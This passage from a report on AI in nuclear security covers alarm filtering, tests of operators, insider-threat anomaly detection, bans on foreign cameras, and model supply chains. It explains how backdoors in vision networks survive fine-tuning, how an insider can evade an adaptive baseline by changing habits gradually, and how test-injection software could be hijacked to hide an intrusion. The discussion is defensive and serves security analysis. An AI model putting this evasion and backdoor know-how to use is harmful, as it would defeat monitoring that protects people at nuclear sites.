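Managers can also lose the benefit by cutting staff. The experts surveyed by Baweja and colleagues list fewer staff hours for routine monitoring as a possible measure of an AI project's success. If a site halves its alarm station staff because there are fewer alarms, it will have too few people there during a storm or a real attack. Before the intrusion at Y-12, headquarters officials had planned to cut security spending, which they attributed mainly to changes in the site's footprint and to new technology. The guard contractor had already ended nightly interior patrols and announced 70 job cuts, which it cancelled after the intrusion.

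### Ranking alarms instead of suppressing them

Software can also rank alarms by how suspicious they are, without removing any from the operator's screen. On an ordinary day with 1,000 alarms, the operator finishes assessing most of them before the next arrives, so the order hardly matters. The operator still checks an intruder's alarm if the software ranks it too low, but ranking doesn't reduce the day's eight hours of assessment.

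Ranking matters when alarms pile up. If a storm sets off 100 alarms in ten minutes and each takes 30 seconds to assess, one operator needs 50 minutes to clear them. If he takes them in order of arrival, an alarm waits about 20 minutes on average. If the software puts the intruder's alarm first, he reaches it as soon as he has assessed the current picture. In the earlier example, the guards had only 90 seconds to spare after an alarm at the fence, so the order could decide whether they arrive in time.

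If the software ranks the intruder's alarm last during a storm, the operator may reach it half an hour too late. A low rank then has nearly the same effect as suppression, although the alarm remains on record. A site could limit the delay by setting a maximum wait, after which a second operator takes the alarm or a guard goes to the zone.

Operators may also start to dismiss low-ranked alarms out of habit, without looking closely, after seeing thousands of them turn out to be rabbits. The software could show the ranks only when there is a queue, so that operators judge each picture without a hint the rest of the time.

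### Checking the filter and the operators

Operators can't tell from a low number of alarms whether nothing is happening at the fence or the filter is hiding too much. If an update caused the filter to hide 10% of intrusions instead of 2%, operators would still see about 50 alarms a day, and the monthly report would look as good as before. Y-12 had this kind of false assurance without any filter. Its managing contractor received an "excellent" rating for security in the year before the intrusion, and officials later told the House Armed Services Committee that contractors' self-assessments were more about the status of processes than about whether security worked.

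One way to find faults in the filter is to return a random sample of suppressed alarms to the operators' normal queue, unmarked. Ten a day would raise the load from 50 to 60. Operators would judge these alarms independently, because they would not know what the filter had decided. They may find staff whom the filter took for animals, or a camera that has slipped out of position. But the sample would almost certainly miss a real intruder, because it covers only about 1% of the 950 suppressed alarms. Even if it included him, he would probably be gone by the time anyone looked.

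The weekly zone tests give a more direct measure. A 20-zone site makes 1,040 test crossings a year, and a filter that hides 2% of them would suppress about 21 alarms. Staff could check whether those 21 crossings share a posture, a camera or a type of weather, provided the site keeps the suppressed alarms with their video. Sites do not always keep even simpler records well. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Audit Report* on alarm maintenance found that the Hanford site in Washington State could improve how it collected and analysed data on false and nuisance alarms.

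A site can test its operators by inserting unannounced staged intrusions among the alarms, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. The tests also make operators see intrusions more often. With 50 alarms a day, one daily test means that about 2% of alarms show a person crossing the fence. A station with 1,000 alarms a day would need 20 tests to reach the same share, so a filter that reduces the number of alarms also reduces the number of tests needed.

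The tests need to vary, however. If operators respond to the frequency of each kind of target, as the players of the baggage game did, a daily test with a walking intruder may do little to help them notice a crawling one. With five ways of crossing, the site would need three tests a day to keep each above 1% of the alarms. Results for individual operators also build up slowly. It takes 59 correct assessments in a row to support a rate of 95%. At one test a day, the station could collect these in two months, but if ten operators share the tests equally, each needs more than a year and a half.

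Inserted tests carry two risks. First, an operator may mistake a real intruder for a test, so the system should announce a test only after the operator has made a decision, and staff should treat every unannounced alarm as real. Second, anyone who took control of the software that puts recorded intruders on the operator's screen could use it to show recorded footage of empty ground and hide a real crossing. Live staged crossings avoid the second risk and also test the sensor and filter, but they take more staff.

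Showing the filter's uncertainty may reduce automation bias, but a percentage alone can mislead. A score of 50% may mean that the picture is clear but the shape is ambiguous, or that fog has hidden everything. The operator needs to look more closely at the video in the first case, and to use another sensor or send a guard in the second. A message such as "view blocked, cannot judge" makes clear which case applies. Even when the score is high, intruders are so rare that nearly every alarm marked "probably a person" will be an animal or a member of staff, and operators may learn to disregard the label.

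A specialist consulted by Baweja and colleagues proposed testing AI against people to find where it helps and where it might "even hinder security". An alarm station could do this by giving its operators the same mixture of staged intrusions and ordinary alarms under each design, including one with no software. It could then compare the share of intruders that operators recognise in time for guards to reach them.

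## Software that looks for insiders

Fence sensors and badge checks do little against an insider, who is allowed to be on the site. Researchers are therefore testing software that searches records of staff activity for unusual behavior.

### The sabotage at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium opened a valve by hand and drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine of the Doel 4 reactor. The valve was designed to empty the oil quickly in case of fire. According to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*, 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes. The turbine, in the non-nuclear part of the plant, was seriously damaged, and the reactor shut down automatically. The reactor restarted on 19 December, according to *Doel 4*, a statement by the operator, Electrabel. VRT NWS puts the repairs at about €30 million, while Galindo's *Police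 call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* gives more than €100 million.

World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reports that within a week the regulator thought a worker had probably acted deliberately. Investigators concluded that an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area had opened the valve, but they never identified him. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that the investigating magistrate closed the case after seven years without charging anyone. Federal prosecutors still had to decide whether the evidence against certain people justified a criminal trial, and no later decision appears to be public. The motive is also unknown, although a Belgian official said in 2014 that investigators were focusing on terrorism.

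The laboratory specialists surveyed by Baweja and colleagues cite Doel to show the limits of relying mainly on badge records and CCTV. The case is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the plant had no camera near the valve and, according to The Brussels Times, its badge system "left a lot to be desired". Better camera coverage and badge records might have identified a suspect, although even a perfect badge record would only have listed people who were allowed to be there.

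Afterwards the regulator required more cameras, changes to the badge system, and a rule that staff enter certain areas only in pairs, as The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* reports. The pairing rule deals most directly with what happened at Doel, since a colleague can see what someone does inside, but it fails if the two people are working together.

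### What software could have seen

Software that tracked only who went through which door would probably have found nothing odd at Doel, because the saboteur was where his job allowed him to be. A position sensor on the valve he opened, linked to the plant's work orders, could have raised an alarm because nobody had ordered the work and there was no fire. That alarm would need one written rule and no machine learning. If the oil drained at a steady rate and someone had closed the valve within five minutes, about 86% of the oil would have remained, though this might not have saved the turbine.

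Investigators also gathered evidence of locks filled with glue and pumps that someone had shut down. Software could compare the badge records for several such incidents. Suppose 5% of a site's 1,000 workers are in the relevant area during each of three incidents. If their movements were independent, the expected number present at all three would be 1,000 × 0.05³, or about 0.1, so a name that appeared three times would stand out. But a maintenance crew assigned to that area would also appear three times, so the comparison could shorten a list of suspects without establishing who was responsible.

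Combining separate records can also reveal that someone is using another person's credentials. *A Framework for Data-Driven Physical Security and Insider Threat Detection* (2018) gives the example of a device connected to the network inside a building with the credentials of someone who, according to the door records, never entered it. A written rule is enough to detect this too. Machine learning becomes useful when no single record breaks a rule but the combination is unusual for that person.

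### From records to a score

Anomaly detection starts with a period of ordinary work. The software records when each person arrives, which doors he uses and in what order, how long he takes between them, and perhaps which files he opens. From this it estimates how probable each kind of event is, for him and for others in the same job. It then scores new events by how improbable they are. In a simple version,

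score = −log₁₀ P(arrival time) − log₁₀ P(route) − log₁₀ P(computer use)

Suppose a technician comes in at an hour when he arrives one day in 100, takes a route he uses one day in 1,000, and opens files he needs one day in ten. These add 2, 3 and 1 to his score, for a total of 6. A site with a threshold of 5 would flag him.

Adding the scores for the three events assumes that the events are independent, but one innocent cause can explain them all. If a pump fails at night, the technician called in to repair it will arrive late, take an unusual route and open unfamiliar manuals. Work orders help because none of these events is surprising when a night repair has been ordered.

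A combined score also avoids the many flags that separate limits on each measure would produce. If the software tracked 20 independent measures, and each fell outside its limits on one day in 400, about 5% of workers would be flagged on any given day, or nearly 50 people at a site with 1,000 workers.

### Trials at a research reactor

The most detailed nuclear study comes from Sandia and the University of Texas, which connected commercial neural-network software to the door system of the university's research reactor. In *Phase I Closeout Report*, Williams, Abbott and Charlton (2020) describe a 90-day baseline of 13,653 access records and 694 intrusion-sensor records. They expected irregular habits at a teaching laboratory but found clear patterns. Administrative and operating staff arrived within narrow periods. Students as a group arrived at widely varying times, but each of the four whose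 arrivals the team plotted kept to a narrower range.

*A New Approach to Insider Threat Detection & Mitigation for Critical Infrastructure* (Williams, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) extended the study to September 2023, bringing the total to about 135,000 access records and adding a second commercial product. The software learned sequences as well as times, for example that one person usually takes 42 to 66 seconds between two particular doors. The researchers then staged several kinds of insider behaviour. The entries show how many cases the software detected.

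| Staged behaviour | First product, data to March 2020 | First product, to September 2020 | First product, to March 2022 | Second product, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying a door without permission | All | All | All | All |
| Own badge at the entrance, another person's inside | Most | Most | Most | None |
| Another person's badge throughout | None | None | Most | Most |
| Moving towards a restricted area | Not tested | Most | Most | None |
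| Scouting a protected area | Difficult to detect | Difficult to detect | Difficult to detect | None |
| Trying out alarms | Not tested | Difficult to detect | Difficult to detect | None |

The perfect scores in the top row add little, because an ordinary badge reader also blocks people without permission. Borrowed badges are a better test of what learning contributes. The first product initially detected none of the people who used another person's badge throughout, but later detected most of them. Williams and colleagues attribute the improvement to further learning. That is plausible, since the third data set was about four times as large as the second, but routines at the reactor also changed between the periods. The researchers report results as "all", "most" or "no" cases without the number of attempts, so nobody can calculate a confidence bound. They also do not give a rate of false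 flags during ordinary work.

Scouting most resembles the sabotage at Doel, because the insider's presence may look routine even though his purpose is harmful. Neither product could reliably detect scouting. In the first trial, so many people were in the area that the software could not match the movements the sensors registered to individuals. Williams and colleagues suggested having staff carry radiation dosimeters that also record their position. This would show where each person was, but the Doel saboteur was probably allowed to be where he was.

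No comparable trial at a working power reactor appears to be public. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, a review from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025) cover software that watches physical movement, network activity and digital communications. They consider this software harder to introduce than identity checks because it needs more elaborate infrastructure and much more policy work.

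### Ten innocent people for each insider

Suppose a site has 1,000 workers, one of whom is malicious. Its software flags 99% of malicious insiders and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent workers. The chance that a flagged person is the insider is

(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.09

The software flags about ten innocent people for each insider it catches, so about 9% of the people it flags are insiders. For that share to reach half, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.1%.

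A real site would probably do worse, because this calculation covers a single round of screening and assumes there is an insider to find. If the site screens everyone monthly, and one insider is active for one month in ten years, it will receive about 1,200 false flags for one correct one, so it has to plan for nearly all flags being wrong. The effort may still be justified. Baweja and colleagues repeat an earlier finding that insiders carried out or assisted virtually all nuclear thefts whose circumstances are known.

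More data may make much lower error rates possible. *Facade* (2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018 to find unusual access to documents, data stores and internal websites. The system learns who normally uses which resources, and its false-positive rate is as low as 0.0003% per access. If 1,000 workers each passed 20 doors a day, that rate would produce about 22 false flags a year.

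A nuclear site could not assume it would do as well, because Google's figure is for computer records at a far larger organisation. To show with 95% confidence that its false-flag rate was as low as Google's, the site would need about a million entries with no false flags. A site with 20,000 entries a day would record that many in 50 days, but the research reactor has only 135,000 records. The site would also have to check how many insiders the software still caught at such a strict setting.

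### Why staged insiders are weak evidence

Software that looks for insiders is hard to test because there are so few real cases. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) makes the same point about computer records, and Baweja and colleagues warn that the substitute measures evaluators use may not predict performance in real cases. Google simulated insiders to test its system. IPTC-UPM's *AI for Insider Threat Detection* describes a comparison of twelve models on the CERT benchmark, a widely used set of synthetic computer logs.

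In a staged test, the person playing the insider does what the test's designer thinks an insider would do, and the software's developer has often used the same ideas to choose what to measure. In a follow-up test that Williams and colleagues proposed in 2020, a student would enter a restricted room at 11:30 p.m. This would be a fair check of whether the software detects activity at odd hours, but we would learn little about whether it detects an insider who acts during his normal shift, as someone who works in the area easily could.

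If the program that generates synthetic staff gives them more regular habits than real people have, the innocent cases become too easy to recognize and the measured false-positive rate is too low. A site can avoid this by running the software on its own records for several months without acting on the results. Even if those records include no insiders, the site can count how many people the software would have flagged and how long someone would need to clear each of them.

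There is no such remedy for the rate of missed insiders, but the tests can be made harder. People who do not know what the software measures could design the scenarios, and at least some of the staged insiders should be authorised workers who keep their usual hours and depart from their duties in only one action. If the software misses all of these, the site needs another safeguard, such as the pairing rule or a sensor on the equipment.

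### Slow changes in the normal pattern

Routines also change for innocent reasons. The pandemic changed them abruptly in March 2020, between the first and second data sets at the research reactor. Software that never updated its baseline for normal behavior would flag more people over time, and Williams and colleagues see software's ability to adapt to such changes as a way to reduce false positives.

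An insider who changes his habits gradually can avoid detection if the software keeps updating its baseline of his normal behavior. Suppose it flags arrivals more than 45 minutes from a worker's average for the previous month. If he shifts his arrival 15 minutes earlier each month, he never triggers a flag, yet after a year he arrives three hours earlier. An insider may also have been malicious already when the baseline period began, in which case the baseline includes his preparations as normal behavior.

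A site can keep an older baseline alongside the current one and compare each worker's behaviour with both. It can also compare workers with colleagues in the same job, whose habits they do not control. Both methods will flag people who have changed shift or taken on new duties, so managers have to keep records of shifts and duties up to date. Tests should include gradual as well as sudden changes, and measure how far a habit moves before the software reacts.

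### The records as a target

The software needs a detailed history of where staff go, when, and with whom. An adversary who obtained that history could learn who has access to sensitive areas and who might be worth bribing or threatening. Baweja and colleagues add that a trained model can leak private information by reproducing parts of its training data. In that case, deleting the original records would not remove the risk.

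Tampering could be more serious than theft. An insider who maintains the system might remove his own flags or see how close he is to being flagged. The first product in the Texas trial could also control doors and start an emergency lockdown, so anyone who took it over, or a false flag at the wrong moment, might keep guards or reactor operators from reaching places where they were needed. The installers first tested it on a small part of the building, using a duplicate server, and corrected minor communication and access errors before extending it.

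Software that only reads copies of the records, and cannot change the door system or the originals, would do much less harm if it failed. The site could also store flags where the people who maintain the software cannot alter them, and delete detailed histories once they are no longer needed for the baseline. But early deletion makes it harder to investigate sabotage discovered late, so the site has to choose deliberately how long to keep the histories.

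### A check before an accusation

Supporters of these systems accept that most flags will be wrong. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a single deviation shows only that something has changed and someone should look into it. They compare it to high blood pressure, which no doctor would use alone to diagnose a serious illness. Baweja and colleagues likewise want AI to support decisions about insiders, but want people to remain responsible for those decisions.

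A quick check of each flag can make the remaining flags much more reliable. Suppose a supervisor compares each flag with the rota and the work orders, and this clears 95% of the innocent people and, by mistake, 10% of the insiders. In the earlier example, about 64% of the remaining flags would then be right, instead of 9%. But the improvement depends on using information that distinguishes insiders from innocent people. A supervisor who asked only whether the Doel saboteur had a reason to be in the area would probably have cleared him.

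The 2023 paper gives an invented example of a flag with an innocent explanation. Jane, a student working at a university reactor, accepts her adviser's invitation to observe a project in a part of the building where she has not worked before. She goes several times during her usual hours. The software correctly detects a change, but the mistake was that neither she nor her adviser told security. A phone call would resolve the flag, which should then lead to a better procedure for temporary duties.

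### Effects on staff

Even a quick check burdens the person being checked, and some workers are likely to be falsely flagged more often than others. If false flags are spread at random at a rate of 1% a month, each worker has about an 11% chance of at least one in a year. If the same number of flags falls entirely on the tenth of the workforce with the most irregular hours, each worker in that group has about a 72% chance. The group might include carers, people with medical appointments, or staff who cover for absent colleagues. INSA (2022), a US intelligence and national security association, warns that insider programmes become less accurate when their data do not represent the people they judge. A site can check for uneven flagging by comparing false flags across jobs, shifts and other groups.

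Judging each worker against their own habits should reduce the unevenness, but it requires closer surveillance of everyone. The Texas researchers anonymised their data and analysed staff by category, partly to avoid privacy problems. They acknowledge that a system in use would identify individuals, which some countries' limits on workplace AI may restrict. Their study therefore gives little idea of how people would respond to personal monitoring.

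Staff reactions to monitoring matter for security because colleagues may notice things that door records don't contain, such as threats, distress or a person handling equipment he has no work on. In their slides *A New Approach to Insider Threat Detection & Mitigation*, Williams, Abbott and colleagues (2024) claim that data-driven monitoring eases common problems with systems for reporting behaviour, but their study did not measure reporting. Monitoring might encourage staff to report concerns by helping to support their accounts. It might also discourage them if they assume that the software will notice, or fear that a report will add to someone's score. A site could find out by counting reports before and after it introduces the software, and by asking staff in confidence whether they would still raise a concern.

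Failing to find an insider also harms staff. Electrabel says the events at Doel had psychological and social consequences for its employees. Because no culprit was identified, the investigators' conclusion left everyone who had worked in that part of the plant under suspicion.

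## Foreign cameras and borrowed models

Nuclear sites buy their cameras from outside companies and often get the software that interprets the pictures from them too. Governments have responded mainly by restricting equipment from particular manufacturers, especially the Chinese camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. A site can usually find out who made a camera, but finding out where a trained network came from is much harder.

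### What the camera rules cover

Section 889 of the US defence authorisation act for 2019 names five Chinese companies. For Hikvision, Dahua and the radio manufacturer Hytera, it covers equipment used for certain purposes. The Security Industry Association's *Section 889 Compliance* lists the physical security surveillance of critical infrastructure as one of them.

Since August 2019, federal agencies have been barred from buying products in which this equipment is a substantial or essential component. Since August 2020, they have also been barred from signing or renewing a contract with a company that uses such products, even in work unrelated to the government. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020) explains that the second ban applies to the main contractor but not to its subcontractors. A company can declare that it has no such equipment after a "reasonable inquiry"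 into information it already holds, without an audit.

Section 889 therefore does not bind a utility with no federal contracts or grants, but the contractor that runs a weapons site such as Y-12 has to comply. The 2020 rule applied only to the company that signed the contract, so a reactor owned by a sister company could keep its cameras. The agencies were considering extending the rule to affiliates. The restrictions also cover grants, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *What is Section 889 of the FY 2019 NDAA?* (2022), so a reactor developer could not spend a federal grant on these cameras.

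The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorises electronic devices for sale in the United States, so its decisions affect every buyer. In 2022 it blocked new surveillance models from the listed companies. *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* (Deng, 2026) reports that the FCC decided in June 2026 to stop the import and marketing of older models as well, but that businesses that already had the equipment would not be immediately affected. Since 13 October, the FCC has also refused devices from other manufacturers that contain certain components from listed companies. According to *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026), the first two it blocked had a Huawei subsidiary's chip that is advertised as having built-in face detection.

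The British rule applies to fewer organisations but names no company. In November 2022, the Cabinet Office minister Dowden (2022) told government departments to stop installing surveillance equipment at sensitive sites if its maker is subject to China's National Intelligence Law. He also advised them to keep such equipment off their core networks and to consider removing it early. IFSEC Insider's *Hikvision reaffirms commitment to UK market following ‘extensive engagement’ with Government* reports that the Cabinet Office later told Hikvision by letter that the policy did not apply to private businesses. The government does not publish its definition of a sensitive site, but the letter gave defence and intelligence facilities as examples. The instruction therefore does not seem to cover private nuclear operators. For sites like theirs, *Security Update on Surveillance Equipment* (2023), from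 the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), recommends the NPSA's guidance on choosing suppliers.

Most sensitive British sites never had these cameras, and about half of those that did had replaced them by April 2024, according to Hansard (2024), the record of Parliament. Hansard's *Written Statements* (2025) records the government's statement in November 2025 that all the sites it had originally identified had finished replacing them. Neither statement gives the number of sites or cameras. No private nuclear operator in either country appears to have published a figure for its replacements.

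### Four separate concerns

The debate about these cameras mixes together four concerns that call for different evidence and different remedies.

The best documented risk is an ordinary software flaw that lets an outsider in. Cybernews' *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting China-made Dahua cameras* mentions two flaws in Dahua equipment, disclosed in 2021, that let an attacker bypass the login. The US cybersecurity agency was still warning about them in 2024. In October 2026, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that hackers had taken over Dahua cameras and recorders, changed their settings and created new accounts. *Ukraine warns hackers are exploiting Chinese-made Dahua surveillance cameras* (Antoniuk, 2026) says the hackers seem to have used the manufacturer's cloud service, which can reach cameras behind a firewall. The Ukrainian team did not identify the attackers. Ukrainian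 officials worried about Russian intelligence, which illustrates that a flaw in a Chinese camera can help any attacker who finds it.

Manufacturers can build remote access into their products openly, as Dahua does with the cloud service that customers use to view their own cameras. Governments worry more about hidden access, which is hard to tell from a mistake. In 2023, a British parliamentarian called a Hikvision flaw shown by the BBC a "backdoor", while the minister who answered treated it as a matter for routine updates, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hikvision* (2023). Neither government appears to have published evidence that either company used hidden access to spy on a customer.

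The bans are partly responsible for the loss of vendor support. If a US site had 100 cameras of a banned model and 5% failed each year, it would have to replace five a year with another make, and the new cameras might need fresh tests with the site's software. If the manufacturer also stopped issuing updates, the remaining cameras would keep any flaws that researchers found later. There is little public evidence that this has happened at nuclear sites, but new plants face a similar problem. Case Lackner and Zarka (2026), in *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies*, warn that nuclear construction takes so long that digital systems may be outdated before a plant opens.

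The last concern is that a hostile government could order a manufacturer to help it. Woking News & Mail's *Chinese CCTV restricted by government used in Surrey* reports that Chinese law obliges companies to hand over data on demand, and that the Chinese state owns part of Hikvision. The concern is based on the law and the ownership, not on a known incident. Inspecting a camera cannot rule this out, because the order might come years later and be carried out through an update.

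Hikvision told Deng that the FCC's decision was "not based on technical evidence or findings" and was politically motivated. The company also denies being a threat to British national security, and in June Hikvision (2026) released a white paper on its cybersecurity practices. Its objection is reasonable on hidden access, because governments have published so little about it, but it does not address the concern about jurisdiction, which would apply even to a camera with no flaws.

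| Concern | Effect of installing every update | Effect of an isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Removes it once a fix exists | Keeps out remote attackers, but not insiders |
| Deliberate remote access | May leave it in place or add it | Blocks it while the network stays isolated |
| Loss of support | None, if updates have stopped | Makes old flaws harder to reach |
| Hostile jurisdiction | Gives the manufacturer another chance to make changes | Stops data leaving, but not tampering before delivery |

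### Where a detector comes from

The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* reports that Hikvision and Huawei now ship cameras with built-in vision and language models. Replacing such a camera also removes its model, but the new system may depend on another model from a source that nobody at the site has checked.

A developer usually starts with a network that another organisation has trained, as Sandia did in 2017, then trains it further ("fine-tunes" it) on pictures from public collections, suppliers or the site's own cameras. Open software libraries decode the video and run the calculations. Later updates may replace the libraries, the network's weights (the internal numbers set by training), or both.

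A finished model file does not normally contain a reliable history of how the model was made. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, but the release may not include the training data. *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2025) notes that a buyer may know only some, or none, of what went into a model's training.

A country-of-origin rule works poorly for models. Suppose a European company adapts a network from a Chinese university, which trained it on photographs from a US website with labels from contractors in several other countries. The invoice will list the product as European. A ban on Chinese products might miss it, while a ban on anything derived from a Chinese model might exclude many useful systems. Neither ban would help if someone had tampered with the photographs on the US website.

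A developer's jurisdiction matters differently for a downloaded model than for a cloud-connected camera, which its developer can change after delivery. The developer of a model stored on an isolated computer has no such access, so the risk comes from what the file already contained and any later version the site accepts.

Recent rules still identify products by the company that makes them. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to The Vanguard USA's *FCC blocks two devices over Huawei unit HiSilicon's chip*. An agency can easily find a product with DeepSeek's name on it, but may have trouble finding another company's product built on a DeepSeek model. The FCC's component rule covers hardware, so it apparently does not cover model weights that a camera maker downloads. One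 specialist whom Baweja and colleagues consulted advised against language models "trained by a potentially hostile country or organization". That is a sensible first check, but it works only if the buyer can find out who trained the model.

Developing a system in-house does not avoid the problem. Case Lackner and Zarka point out that in-house systems tend to rely on the same few suppliers for models and hardware, and that Nvidia had between 70% and 90% of the market for AI chips at the end of 2024. Two competing products may therefore share a component that could make both fail.

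### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that it learns something its developers did not intend. Ordinary tests should reveal poisoning that makes the model worse in general. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model works normally until a particular trigger appears and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Backdoors are added during training, whereas patterned clothing exploits a weakness the network already has.

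In *BadNets*, the classic demonstration of a backdoor, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network that recognised US traffic signs normally but mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when a trigger was present. After they retrained it to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by an average of 25%.

The way training works helps explain this. In a simple last layer, each training picture changes a weight by

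change in weight = −learning rate × error × strength of the feature

If a feature responds only to the trigger, its strength is zero in every ordinary picture from the site. Fine-tuning on those pictures therefore leaves the weight on that feature unchanged, however many are used. Real features overlap, so fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor without the developer knowing it was there. Developers also often replace the last layer, which removes the direct link to the attacker's chosen answer. But if earlier layers still react strongly to the trigger, the new layer receives a signal it was not trained on and may give a wrong answer.

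No public experiment appears to have tested a backdoor in alarm video from a nuclear perimeter. Such an attack would be harder than *BadNets* might suggest. The attacker would have to tamper with a network or data set that the supplier later used, perhaps years in advance, and the trigger would have to remain recognisable when filmed by the site's cameras, at their distance and in the available light. The attack would be easier for someone who works for the supplier and knows which site will receive the model.

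### What safeguards can find

A software inventory lists every library and its version. A model inventory adds the original network, its publisher, the training data, each round of fine-tuning, and a digital fingerprint of each file. When researchers disclose a flaw in a library, the site can use the inventory to find the affected equipment quickly. Sandia could start such an inventory for DMA when it rewrites the prototype code, before the planned cyber analysis.

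An inventory depends on what suppliers know and disclose, and nuclear sites have had trouble even with ordinary parts. Case Lackner and Zarka cite a 1990 US audit that found confirmed or suspected counterfeit or non-conforming parts at over 60% of the country's operating nuclear plants. A neural network is harder to check than a suspect bolt, which engineers can put in a testing machine, because they generally cannot work out everything the network will do from its weights.

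Inspecting the training data helps only a little. If 100 of 100,000 photographs are poisoned, a reviewer who checks 1,000 at random has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Even then, the reviewer might not recognise it as suspicious, because it may look like an ordinary photograph with a wrong label.

Signing an update lets the site detect later changes to it, as with signed camera pictures. A valid signature does not show that the training data were clean, because a supplier can unknowingly sign a model that already has a backdoor. Old versions also keep their valid signatures, so the site's equipment should check version numbers and refuse to reinstall a version with a known flaw.

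Isolating cameras from other networks protects them against remote access. Surrey County Council uses Hikvision cameras in its libraries and told the Local Democracy Reporting Service that they have no connection to the internet or its corporate networks, which leaves physical access as the main remaining risk. This argument works well for simple cameras, provided they really are isolated. The Ukrainian cases show that a firewall alone may not be enough if a camera's cloud service is active. Isolation also slows updates, because someone has to carry them in and check them. It doesn't protect against a backdoor in a detector, because the trigger is something in the camera's view.

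Acceptance tests measure how the network treats ordinary intruders, so a network with a backdoor can pass them as easily as a clean one. Suppose the trigger would appear by chance on one person in a million. A 20-zone site runs 1,040 test crossings a year, so it would have about a 0.1% chance of encountering the trigger in that year. Case Lackner and Zarka conclude that even very thorough testing cannot fully establish that an AI system is trustworthy, and that people should keep the authority to make decisions at nuclear sites.

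Retraining from scratch removes whatever was hidden in the borrowed weights, but few sites have enough pictures of their own, and outside pictures may bring the problem back. The site's own labels also need protection. The weekly tests provide 52 crossings a year in each zone. If someone labelled all of one zone's crossings as harmless, only 5% of the site's crossings would be mislabelled, but the network might learn to ignore people in that zone. Someone other than the person who entered the labels should therefore check them zone by zone.

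A second network with a different origin offers some protection during an attack. If each network wrongly saw a person in 5% of the site's 7,300 yearly nuisance alarms, one network would pass 365 of them to the operator. If either of two networks could pass an alarm and their errors were independent, the total would be about 712, or two a day instead of one. In return, an intruder with a trigger for one network would still have to get past the other. That protection disappears if both suppliers started from the same poisoned network, so the site needs to compare their model inventories before it buys the second network.

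## How airport screening algorithms are certified

Nobody can find a neural network's weaknesses by inspecting its weights, so a nuclear operator has to rely on tests. Aviation authorities have the same problem with airport scanners, whose software marks possible threats in bags and on passengers' bodies. They have government laboratories test each type of scanner before airports use it.

Some airport screening software uses machine learning. *Automated Threat Recognition For Aviation Security Applications*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes two programs for computed tomography (CT) scanners, which build a three-dimensional X-ray image of a bag. One program uses supervised machine learning and the other uses a convolutional neural network. ExecutiveGov's *Leidos Algorithm for TSA Prohibited Item Detection Moves to Certification Phase* reports that a machine-learning algorithm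 from the contractor Leidos moved on to US certification in 2021 after a trial at Las Vegas airport. The algorithm looks for weapons other than explosives.

### The American process

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sets the standards and buys the machines for US airports. According to *Aviation Security* (2019), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, the standard for each type of machine lists the items the machine must detect, the minimum detection rate and the maximum false alarm rate. The standards are classified because an adversary could use them to choose something the machines are not required to detect.

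Without a limit on false alarms, a machine could pass certification by flagging every bag. In September 2019, the TSA was screening about 5.1 million carry-on bags a day, so each percentage point in the false alarm rate would have meant about 51,000 extra checks a day.

To set a standard for a new explosive, government scientists scan samples and define a range of density and effective atomic number (an average that reflects which elements the explosive contains). Manufacturers then write software to recognise any material within that range. There is no comparable definition of a crawling person in a camera image, which is one reason a perimeter detector is harder to specify.

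The government's Transportation Security Laboratory in New Jersey checks whether the manufacturer's machine detects each category of explosive often enough. A second facility tests the machine's reliability and ease of maintenance. Selected airports then try it in normal use, and the TSA also examines its resistance to cyberattack during these trials. For the standards GAO reviewed, the whole process took two to seven years.

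According to slides by Petracci, a test director for the programme, a 1990 law established certification for explosives detection systems. The test director's office is independent of the research organisation, experts from the National Academy of Sciences developed the protocols, and a third party oversees the tests. The Transportation Security Laboratory also helps manufacturers develop their software by giving them real explosives to work with. The certification tests need different samples and arrangements, because otherwise software may do well by having learned the examples it was given.

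Baum (2012), who visited the laboratory, reported that it keeps a "gold standard" version of every machine in the field. The laboratory therefore has a reference when someone suspects that an airport's machine has changed.

*Smiths Detection CT software achieves TSA Level 2AB certification* (Pack, 2026) reports that in August the company's software for finding prohibited items met the TSA's most rigorous explosive detection standard for checkpoints. Installing CT scanners takes much longer. The airline trade group A4A (2026) told Congress that, at current funding levels, the scanners would not reach all US checkpoints until the 2049 fiscal year, although the TSA has said that adequate funding could bring this forward to 2029.

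### The European process

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of 44 states, tests screening equipment through a common programme, and each state then decides whether to approve it. The standards are confidential, and almost all the tests take place in laboratories (ECAC, 2025). Equipment that passes becomes eligible for the European Union's approval mark. The TSA joined the programme in June 2025. ECAC now keeps a separate list for systems that detect prohibited items automatically. ECAC (2026) counted over 100 tests allocated in 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

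The manufacturer's staff train the testers to use the machine and must then leave. The testers first run a reduced version of the test to see whether the full one is worth the expense. If the machine does badly, the manufacturer may try once to improve it. After the full test, the manufacturer hears the machine's detection rates in a conversation that uses codes for the threats. The only written result is a letter confirming whether the machine met the standard.

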